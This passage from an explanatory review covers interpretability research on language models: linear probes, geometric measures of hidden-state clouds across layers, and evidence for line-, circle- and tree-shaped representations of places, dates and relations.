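Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two categories against each other. On average, the two matching category directions accounted for about 12% of a dilemma direction, compared with 4% for unrelated categories. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as representing the conflict itself. With 16 training pairs per dilemma, much of it could equally be noise. Some of it also reflects writing style, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the other sentences are plain statements.

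### Errors that carry over from the probes

Directions also depend on how researchers compute them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses average states instead of probe weights for its interventions because trained weights also cancel noise. In the earlier verb example, the difference-of-means and logistic directions had a cosine of 0.71. Reblitz-Richardson found similar cosines, 0.67–0.72, for the moral categories. At the first layer, the directions for different categories also looked more alike when computed as differences of means, with a mean cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for trained probes.

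A probe's direction can be stable across samples and still represent the wrong feature. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated sentiment directions from separate halves of the data. Some probes predicted sentiment accurately even though their directions varied from sample to sample. But consistent directions could reflect sentence length rather than sentiment. Resampling can't detect this because every sample has the same bias.

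Comparing probe directions doesn't show that the model uses them. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a category's direction had the largest effect on text about that category, but ran no control with random directions and describes the result as preliminary.

Finally, probes give directions only for properties that someone has labelled. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the states of moral sentences by similarity alone, the groups barely matched the six categories, even though the probes could identify those categories almost perfectly. The best match was 0.03 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the categories explained very little about how the states were arranged.

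## How is the shape of a whole layer measured, and how does it change with depth?

Unlike probes, geometric measures can describe a layer without labels. A researcher runs several thousand texts through a model, usually records one state per text at each layer, and treats each layer's states as a cloud of points. Some measures describe the shape of one cloud, such as how many dimensions it fills. Others compare the clouds from two layers or two models. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that studies differ substantially in what they measure, which makes their results hard to compare.

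### How many dimensions does a cloud fill?

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular axes through a cloud, in order of how much the states vary along them. The variance along an axis is its eigenvalue, λ. When all eigenvalues are equal, the states vary equally in every direction. When one is far larger than the rest, the cloud is close to a line. The *participation ratio* converts the eigenvalues into a number of dimensions:

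participation ratio = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

For the eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, it is 100 / 66, or about 1.5. *Effective rank* uses entropy instead. If p is each eigenvalue's share of the total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

which gives 1.9 for shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use a general entropy formula that covers both measures:

S = ln(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

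The exponential of S equals the participation ratio when α is 2, and approaches the effective rank as α approaches 1.

Some studies calculate the effective rank from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) uses this version, known as RankMe. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the result is higher than when it is calculated from the eigenvalues.

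| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Effective rank from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 100, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

All three measures count straight axes. Points on a circle vary equally along two axes, so their participation ratio is 2, even though the angle alone is enough to locate a point. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, which is 1 for a circle.

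The common TwoNN estimator of intrinsic dimension needs only the distances from each state to its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius. If states are spread evenly around a point, the chance that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds 2 is therefore 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a plane and 1/1,024 in ten dimensions. Ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension, and the most likely value for n states is

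d = n / Σ ln μ

Three states with ratios of 1.5, 1.2 and 2.0 give an estimate of 3 / (0.41 + 0.18 + 0.69), or about 2.3. With so few states, the standard error is about 1.4, so real estimates use thousands of states.

The estimate also depends on scale. The more texts a researcher samples, the closer the nearest neighbours are, and at very short distances noise tends to push the estimate up. At long distances, the curvature of the cloud can distort it. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, therefore applied TwoNN to a quarter of their data, a size at which the estimate changed little. A newer estimator, GRIDE, compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbour with the distance to the k-th. It finds the d that makes the observed ratios most likely under

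f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

where B(k, k) is a normalising constant. With k = 1, this is the same as TwoNN. Researchers try several values of k and choose one from a range where the estimate is stable.

A stable dimension estimate can still be too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tested TwoNN and a related estimator on artificial data of known dimension. Both underestimated high dimensions, and the error grew as the true dimension increased.

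### Narrow cones and oversized coordinates

A cloud is *anisotropic* if its states point in some directions more than others. One measure is the average cosine similarity between states from unrelated texts. It is close to 0 if the states point in all directions equally, and close to 1 if they lie in a narrow cone. Another measure is the share of variance along the first principal axis, which is 80% if the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1.

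These two measures can conflict. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because of their large first entry. But that entry is the same in both states, so it adds nothing to the variance. If we subtract the average state, (10, 0), from each, the cosine becomes −1.

Schulte and Rügamer measured average cosines of about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Outside the last layer, the values changed little with depth. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, however, cite earlier work in which Pythia models were less anisotropic than other transformers. These results seem to depend on which tokens and measure a study uses.

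Very large coordinates also affect distances. If one of the 4,096 entries of a state has a standard deviation 100 times that of each of the others, it accounts for 71% of the average squared distance between states, and any measure based on distances mostly describes that one entry. The same problem arises when the variation is concentrated along a direction rather than an entry. Li and Subramani found dominant directions with over 90% of the variation, which keep the participation ratio below 1.24 however much information the other directions contain.

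Rescaling every entry to the same variance solves this problem, but it makes noisy entries count as much as informative ones. Whitening, which also removes correlations between entries, has the same drawback.

### Comparing two layers

The earlier four-cities example shows how the main comparison measures work. In layer A, the two European cities were close together and so were the two American ones. In layer B, the four cities formed a rectangle with a second, north–south axis.

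*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of states in each layer and correlates the two lists:

RSA score = correlation(distances in layer A, distances in layer B)

The six distances are 0.2, 0.2, 4, 4, 4 and 4 in layer A, and 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 in layer B, so the score is 0.87. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead. That would lower the score to 0.5 here, because the four longer distances in layer A are 4.005 or 4.000 before rounding, and this negligible difference affects the ranks as much as a large one would.

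*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) works with dot products. If X and Y contain the states from the two layers, with one row per text and the average state subtracted, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the cities, this is 16² / (16 × 18.4), which is again 0.87. A score of 1 means that the clouds are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall size.

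*Neighbour overlap* is the average share of each state's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both layers:

overlap = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

With k = 1, the overlap for the cities is 1. With k = 2, it is 0.5, less than the 0.67 expected from random neighbours. Most of these scores make the layers look very similar, even though a linear probe can read latitude from layer B but not from layer A.

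One outlier can also change CKA a lot. Suppose each state has a single entry, and four texts have the values 1, −1, 1 and −1 in one layer and 1, 1, −1 and −1 in another. The CKA between the two layers is 0. Adding a fifth text with a value of 20 in both layers raises it to 0.98.

Small samples also raise CKA. If two layers' states are random and unrelated, CKA is roughly d / (n + d), where n is the number of texts and d is the number of entries in each state. With 2,048 entries, that is 0.17 for 10,000 texts but 0.67 for 1,000, so a CKA of 0.6 means little unless we know the sample size.

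Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, tried all three measures and could interpret only the CKA results. They mainly used a fourth, *information imbalance*. For each of N states, they find its nearest neighbour in space A and look up that neighbour's rank in space B:

imbalance from A to B = (2 / N) × average rank in B

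The imbalance from A to B is close to 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and close to 1 if A gives no information about neighbours in B. Unlike the other measures, it can differ by direction. It may be lower from A to B than from B to A if A contains all the distinctions in B and more.

### Expansion and compression

Valeriani and colleagues described a pattern of expansion and contraction that later work on language models took up, but their main evidence came from proteins and images. They studied three ESM-2 models, which predict missing amino acids in proteins, and three Image GPT models, which generate images pixel by pixel. They averaged the states over each sequence to get one point per protein or image.

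In the protein models, intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the layers, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to 5–7 in all three and rose again at the end. In the image models, it peaked at 25–32. In the two larger image models, it then fell to a minimum of about 22, 40% of the way through the layers, before rising to a second, less pronounced peak.

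Each state's nearest neighbours changed at the same time. In the early layers of the protein models, only about half of them stayed the same from one layer to the next. In the larger models, over 90% stayed the same in the layers where the dimension was low.

For language, Valeriani and colleagues reported only preliminary results. Llama-2-70B had a more complicated curve, with three peaks and two minima.

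Cheng and colleagues then studied five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They sampled 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text and recorded the state at the last token. They estimated intrinsic dimension with GRIDE on sets of 10,000 sequences, most often with k = 32. Halving or doubling k barely changed the curves.

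The dimension was in the tens, although the states had 4,096 entries. In four models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second, usually smaller peak near the end.

When the researchers shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak was also absent before training, and in Pythia it grew during training. These controls show that the peak depends on coherent input and on what the model has learned, and doesn't simply result from passing vectors through 32 layers.

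Cheng and colleagues also found that texts that were neighbours in the peak layers were often far apart at the input. Neighbours in one model's peak layers tended to be neighbours in another's. This suggests that the middle layers group texts by something other than their surface form, and that different models partly share this grouping.

Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error. A higher peak went with lower error too, but that correlation (−0.46) could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Both results use 15 combinations of model and text collection. These include only five models, which differ in many other ways, so even the stronger correlation is tentative.

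### Can the dimension really increase?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that such curves can't represent true intrinsic dimension, because that dimension can't increase from one layer to the next. Neural networks consist almost entirely of functions that stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can bend a line or squash it to a point, but can't turn it into a surface.

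They have a simpler argument for language models. The vocabulary is finite, so we can list all possible texts. Each text produces one state at its last position, so we can list the states too, and any set of points that we can list has dimension 0.

The argument about stretching applies less directly to language models, because attention adds information from the rest of the text to the state at the last position. The cloud of states at that position could therefore gain dimensions without contradicting the theorem, which applies to the states at all positions taken together.

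The argument from a finite vocabulary is correct, but it applies at distances far smaller than those between neighbouring states in any sample. A ball of thread, for example, is one-dimensional up close but fills three dimensions at a larger scale. An estimate based on the 32nd and 64th neighbours describes the larger scale. It can be informative, but it is not the dimension in the strict mathematical sense.

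Schulte and Rügamer agreed that the curves reflect something real and investigated what it might be. They found that in the early layers of three language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If a state's two nearest neighbours move from distances of 1 and 1.5 to distances of 5 and 5.5, the ratio of the distances falls from 1.5 to 1.1, and the intrinsic dimension estimated from such ratios rises from 2.5 to 10.5.

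They also found that the states became longer with depth. Length alone can't explain the peak, because doubling all the distances would leave the ratios unchanged. The entropy of the eigenvalues matched the estimated dimension most closely, rising and falling almost in step with it. They concluded that the curves mostly reflect how evenly the variance is spread across directions, and recommended reporting entropy as well.

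### One text or many?

Skean and colleagues found a pronounced dip in eigenvalue entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, which seems to be the opposite of a high-dimensional middle phase. They call this dip a compression valley. It was deeper in larger Pythia models, while BERT's curve was much flatter.

The results differ because the studies measured different sets of states. Cheng and colleagues compared the last-token states of thousands of texts, whereas Skean and colleagues calculated the entropy of all the token states within one text. Schulte and Rügamer applied an entropy measure from the same family to the last-token states of 10,000 texts and found that it rose and then fell with depth. The results are compatible because, in the early to middle layers, different texts spread out over more directions while the tokens of a single text become more alike. Cosine similarities fit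 this account. Schulte and Rügamer found that the similarity between texts changed little with depth, but they cite another study, of Llama, in which the similarity between tokens of the same text increased.

A single token could also produce such a valley. Ten perpendicular token states of equal length have an effective rank of 10. If one becomes 30 times as long, the effective rank drops to 1.1, although the other nine haven't changed. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't prove that the model has discarded information about most of the tokens.

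Skean and colleagues suggest that the valley comes from training models to predict the next item in a sequence. An image model trained this way also had a dip in entropy and a peak in accuracy in its middle layers. In four image models with other training objectives, accuracy rose through the last layer. This is some evidence for their explanation, but the models also differ in other ways.

### Middle layers on practical tasks

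Skean and colleagues also tested how useful each layer's states are for classifying, clustering and ranking texts. They used 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one, and the average improvement was 2% to 16%, depending on the model. The best layer was often near the middle.

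Choosing the best of many layers may explain some of the smaller improvements, but not a gain of 16%. The last layer's states are used to predict the next token, so it isn't surprising that they are less suited to comparing whole texts.

It is less clear that compression makes the middle layers useful. In Pythia-410M, a layer's entropy and several other measures were strongly associated with the layer's score on the tasks. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reported a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of Llama-3-8B's intermediate layers and performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The paper calls this correlation strongly negative, but it accounts for only 18% of the variation in performance.

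Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that a layer's intrinsic dimension also corresponds closely to how well that layer predicts people's brain responses to language. However, many quantities rise or fall smoothly over depth, so it is easy to find two that match. Because neighbouring layers are similar, a match across 24 or 32 layers is much weaker evidence than a match across as many independent observations.

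### What labels add

Researchers need labels to connect a layer's shape to what the model knows, because measuring dimension or entropy across depth doesn't identify that knowledge. A layer with an intrinsic dimension of 20, for example, could represent geography, grammar or neither. A simple way to use labels is to count how many of a state's nearest neighbours share its label.

Valeriani and colleagues studied proteins that have a common ancestor but very different amino acid sequences, and measured the share of each protein's nearest neighbours that came from the same group. This share rose from almost nothing at the input to about 0.8 where the dimension was low, then fell to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In the image models, the share of neighbours from the same object category, out of 300 categories, was highest about 40% of the way through the layers. In Llama-2-70B, the share of neighbouring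 sentences with the same sentiment was highest 30% of the way through, where the dimension had its first minimum.

Cheng and colleagues found a different relationship when they trained probes on their language models' states. Probes for sentence length and individual words became less accurate as the dimension increased. Probes for swapped words or words that make no sense in context were generally most accurate in the layers where the dimension peaked. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also reached their final accuracy there. Most of these abstract properties remained readable in later layers, so the peak seems to mark where they become readable.

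Valeriani and colleagues associate meaning with low dimension, while Cheng and colleagues associate it with high dimension. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to method, since Valeriani's team averaged the states over all tokens and looked at neighbours, while their own team used the last token and trained probes.

The cities example shows that neighbours and probes can give different results. In layer B, the nearest neighbour of each northern city is a southern one, and vice versa, so the neighbour overlap with the label "north" is 0, although a linear probe scores 100%. This happens because a probe needs only one direction that separates the classes, while neighbours depend on every direction. A high-dimensional layer could therefore make many properties readable without any of them determining which states are close together. This may help explain why the last layer does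 worse on embedding tasks even though trained probes still work well in late layers.

### Two ways to reach the same accuracy

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) found clusters without using labels, then used labels to interpret them. They gave models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families 9,181 MMLU questions from 57 subjects. Some prompts included up to five solved examples (few-shot learning). They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further on similar questions) until the models were about as accurate as with five examples.

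They looked for clusters as follows:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of the states at the last token of the prompt.
2. Use this dimension to estimate how densely the states are packed around each point.
3. Find peaks in the density and assign the surrounding states to them.
4. Merge two peaks if the dip between them is no deeper than chance would produce.

This method doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance. The team compared the clusters with labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

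In Llama-3-8B, the intrinsic dimension rose from about 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak near layer 16 of 32. The peak was 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The number of clusters fell sharply just after the peak. The clusters also corresponded to different things before and after it:

| Highest match with labels | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
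|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects, early layers, five examples | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Answers A–D, later layers, five examples | below 0.05 | about 0.40 | below 0.05 |
| Answers A–D, later layers, fine-tuned | about 0.25 | about 0.45 | about 0.20 |

Without examples, the match between clusters and subjects was below 0.27. With five examples, 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 of Llama-3-8B each consisted mostly of questions from one subject, and related subjects such as physics and chemistry were close together. Fine-tuning mainly changed the second half of the network, where the states formed a few large clusters by answer.

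Doimo and colleagues conclude that examples help a model recognise the subject earlier and more accurately, but repeated wording may explain at least part of this result. The examples came from a set with only five questions per subject, so prompts about the same subject probably shared much of their text. States would then cluster by subject even if the model responded only to the shared wording. This is more plausible because the match peaks as early as layer 3 or 4. A fairer test would use different examples for every question.

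In the later layers, the smaller models' states hardly clustered by answer when the models were given five examples, even though the models were about as accurate as after fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues point out that states can be on the correct side of a boundary without forming separate clusters. A lack of clusters therefore doesn't mean that the answer is missing from the states.

### Different shapes, similar information

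Ben-Artzy and Schwartz provide further evidence that a cloud's overall shape is a poor predictor of what a probe can read from it. They compared transformers with state-space models, which replace attention with a fixed-size summary that they update at each token. They mainly compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B, and Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B.

Across about 500,000 token states, the state-space models had a higher effective rank than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers. The transformers' variation was much more concentrated along one axis. In Jamba2, which combines both kinds of layer, this concentration increased after each attention layer and declined over the following state-space layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore see attention as the main cause of the concentration.

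However, compressing the states to a fixed number of dimensions and putting the reconstructions back into the models degraded the outputs of Pythia and Mamba by similar amounts, except at Mamba's last layer, which was far more sensitive. Probes restricted to the same number of dimensions were also about equally accurate on both models, as were probes trained after the largest principal axes were removed. The dominant axis in transformers doesn't seem to contain most of the information that these probes use.

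At corresponding depths, individual tokens also had similar nearest neighbours in the two architectures. Pythia's neighbours resembled Mamba's after about 4% of Pythia's training, while its anisotropy took about 25% to settle. Two models can therefore differ greatly in an overall measure such as effective rank even when their tokens have similar nearest neighbours.

The researchers also compared the architectures with CKA, after whitening the states to reduce the influence of the dominant axis. Scores were higher for states from sentences about a single relation, such as occupation or genre, than for states from general text. Sample size may account for part of this difference, because small samples can raise CKA scores by chance. The general comparison used about 10,000 tokens, while many relations in the dataset have at most about 1,000 facts.

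These experiments also provide little evidence about whether either architecture stores facts, because the sentences contained the answers. For example, one sentence called *The Simpsons* a sitcom, and the probe had to identify "sitcom" from the state at that word's last token.

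## Are dates, places and categories laid out as lines, circles and trees?

Intrinsic dimension and similar measures describe how many coordinates a layer's states need, but not what those coordinates stand for. A yes-or-no probe only separates two groups. To see how a model arranges cities or months, researchers train probes to predict richer targets, such as a latitude, a position on a circle or a distance in a family tree. With these targets, however, the arrangement can more easily come from the probe rather than the model.

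### Places and dates along straight lines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and works through the Llama-2 models and recorded the state at the last token of each name. They then used ridge regression to predict each place's coordinates or each date. The probe's output is still a dot product, w·x, but now it stands for a number of degrees or years. Training minimises

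Σ (actual value − w·x)² + λ|w|²

and the usual score on new examples is

R² = 1 − Σ (actual − predicted)² / Σ (actual − average)²

R² is 0 if the probe does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 if its predictions are perfect. Even at 0.91, the typical error is about 30% of the typical spread of the values.

These results are for Llama-2-70b. The last two columns give a different measure, the share of other names whose predictions land closer to a name's correct position than that name's own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5.

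| Names | Target | R² | Error, ordinary test | Error, region or period held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | latitude, longitude | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | latitude, longitude | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | latitude, longitude | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
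| News headlines | publication date | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

A neural-network probe raised these R² values by at most 0.015, so the model seems to encode the coordinates almost linearly. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests the model retrieves a rough location whenever it reads a familiar name.

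The last column shows the results of a test of an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raise themselves. If the states only recorded which country a place is in, the probe could give the "France" direction a weight of 2 and the "Japan" direction a weight of 138, roughly the countries' longitudes. Every French town would be placed in the middle of France, and the map would look good, but the probe would have learned the geography from its labels.

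Such a probe would have no weight for a country missing from its training data, so Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time. The error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5, and the probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence for a real map, since the states could also contain broader categories such as continents. The evidence for time is better, because leaving out a whole century barely affected the predicted dates of historical figures. The states therefore probably order people by period.

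A good fit still doesn't show that a model uses the map. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons that respond to place or time and tested their importance with basic interventions. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models whose states order dates more linearly also tend to be better at tasks such as date arithmetic. This correlation was generally strongest for years, especially in English and Chinese. The paper suggests that months and days depend more on the language and the date format. Months and days also repeat, so a straight line may be the wrong shape for them.

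### Why seven days need a circle

Weekdays show the problem most simply. We can number them from 0 to 6, or place them at equal angles around a circle.

| Day | On a line | Angle | On a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 2 | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 3 | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 4 | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
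| Sunday | 6 | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) |

If the days lie on a line from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, two days after Saturday is 5 + 2 = 7, which isn't a day. Renumbering the days doesn't help, because no single linear rule, new = a × old + c, can move every day to the next. After seven steps each day would have to return to its own number, which requires a⁷ = 1 and therefore a = 1. Then 7c must be 0, so no day moves. A model that keeps the days on a line needs an extra step that subtracts 7 from sums above 6.

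On the circle, adding days is a rotation. If v is the angle for the number of days to add, then

new x = x cos v − y sin v

new y = x sin v + y cos v

For a shift of two days, cos v is −0.22 and sin v is 0.97. Applied to Saturday, the formula gives Monday's point, (1, 0), apart from rounding error. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that small networks trained on this kind of wrap-around addition learn to approximate this map, even when their architectures differ.

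Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such circles in ordinary language models. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and fitted a *circular probe*, a linear map from the model's state at the day's name to the day's point on a circle. To limit overfitting, they first reduced the states to the five directions with the most variation. With only seven days to place, a linear map from five dimensions can still come fairly close to a circle, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that the states themselves form one.

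Their better evidence came from a search that used no calendar labels. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, then rebuilt the states from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the states rebuilt from one group formed a circle of the days of the week in order, and those from another formed a circle of the months in order. They picked these groups out by eye, but there are about 20 million ways to order twelve months around a circle, so the months are very unlikely to be in the right order by chance.

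To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the state at the day's name to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with the average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state did. Moving the state to other points in the plane showed that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Intervening in the plane found by the label-free search was nearly as effective as using the fitted circle.

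GPT-2 shows that a model can represent days or months in a circle without being able to do the task. It answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as random guessing among the days or months would. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right.

### A circle that the model doesn't rotate

Engels and colleagues' interventions show that the angle tells later layers which day the prompt named. They would have worked just as well if those layers read off the day and then calculated the answer in some other way, and this seems to be what happens in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how it answers "What month is six months after August?" and found three stages:

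1. Attention brings the month and the number of months to the last position of the prompt.
2. The feed-forward part of layer 18 adds them as ordinary numbers: 6 + 8 = 14.
3. Later layers convert 14 to February.

They tested this by copying part of the state between different kinds of prompt. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the August question into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, copying into an addition problem produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month.

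The model also distinguished a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, although both lead to September. A rotation around a twelve-month circle would have put both at the same point. At the last position, a circular probe couldn't reliably find the circle of answers until layers 22–25, several layers after the addition.

The addition itself still uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. Feucht and colleagues found that the same 28 neurons in layer 18 compute these circles for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Setting the circles to a different sum steered the answers, but the researchers had to enlarge them tenfold, so later layers may also rely on other information.

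The weekday circle may also not be a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the state slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

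Gupta and colleagues then moved the state halfway to a neighbouring day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the ring, in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside the ring. When a prompt led the model to divide its confidence between two days, the states moved towards the centre of the ring instead of into the gap between the days.

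The gaps arise because researchers average the states for each day and draw a smooth curve through the seven averages. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state along this curve at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They conclude that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Part of this pattern comes from the model's tendency to predict weekday names, and weekdays are already discrete, so the result may not apply to colours or years.

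### Distances in a tree

Many relations have neither a line nor a circle as their natural shape. The grammar of a sentence is a tree in which each word depends on another, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the *structural probe*, which looks for a linear map B such that

|B(x − y)|² ≈ number of links between the two words

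where x and y are the words' states. Squaring the distance matters. In "She gave him books", the words "she", "him" and "books" all depend on "gave", so each is one link from "gave" and two links from the others. With ordinary distances, "gave" would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair, which is impossible for three different points. With squared distances, it is easy:

| Word | Position after the map |
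|---|---|
| gave | (0, 0, 0) |
| she | (1, 0, 0) |
| him | (0, 1, 0) |
| books | (0, 0, 1) |

The squared distance is 1 between "gave" and every other word, and 2 between any two of the other words. Any tree can be laid out this way if each link gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from grammar to meaning. A *polar probe* uses distance to predict how closely two things are related and direction to predict the type of relation. After reading "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt," a model might place the ball at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1). The same vector would then separate the two objects in every "left of" pair, wherever they are.

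The test descriptions covered spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps, social interactions and the order of variables. In Llama 3 8B, the predicted distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true ones in layers 12–15, and the score for relation types was about 0.5–0.7. An untrained copy of the model scored close to 0, so the probe's hundreds of dimensions alone don't explain these scores.

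Related objects tend to appear close together in a description, so a probe could predict relations from position in the text. Diego-Simón and colleagues also controlled for this by adding a question that listed all the names in a fixed order, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and probing the names there. Intervening on the probe's directions also shifted the model's answers. But performance declined with more objects, and for metro maps and social interactions, adding just two objects cut the score for relation types by more than half.

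This code can't represent some structures exactly. If Amelia is the mother of both James and Emily, a single vector for "mother of" would put both children at the same point. Metro maps don't fit well in flat space either. *Hyperbolic probes* measure distance in a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes grows in a branching tree. Such a probe may need fewer dimensions for a large tree. But squared distances in flat space can also reproduce any tree, so a better hyperbolic fit doesn't by itself show that the model's states are curved.

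In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for tree structure in models' internal states during a reasoning task. They asked models to find paths through small binary trees with randomly numbered nodes, then probed the states at the nodes in the final answer. One part of the probe predicts the distance between two nodes, and another predicts each node's depth. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family, both did much better than when the researchers shuffled the nodes, especially in layers 25–35. The distance probe also transferred well to larger trees, but the depth probe reached a correlation of only about 0.2–0.3 on them.

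The probe could have scored well on distance just by reading each node's position in the written answer. On a shortest path, two nodes are as far apart in the tree as they are in the answer, so the first and third nodes are two links apart in both. The shuffled comparison can't rule this out because shuffling the nodes also breaks the match between position and tree distance. This would also explain why the probe did better when the model's path was correct, since neighbouring nodes in a wrong path may not be neighbours in the tree. The match isn't perfect, though, because about half of the tasks used longer routes through three given nodes, which can double back.

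Removing the probe's directions lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six directions along which the states in the model's reasoning varied most, so the probe's directions matter for the task. The evidence from mathematical word problems was weaker. The best correlations in the reasoning model were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth, and removing the probe's directions lowered its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for random directions.

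### Testing one shape against another

A researcher who looks only for circles may find one even if another shape fits better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, therefore compared seven shapes on the same states. Each shape specifies how far apart any two labels should be. On a line that runs from 0 to 1 over the year, 1 January and 31 December are almost 1 apart, whereas on a circle they nearly coincide. For each shape, they fitted a linear map W that reproduced these distances as closely as possible, then measured its *stress* on held-out examples:

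stress = Σ (|W(x − y)| − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

with both sums over pairs of states x and y. Lower stress means a better fit.

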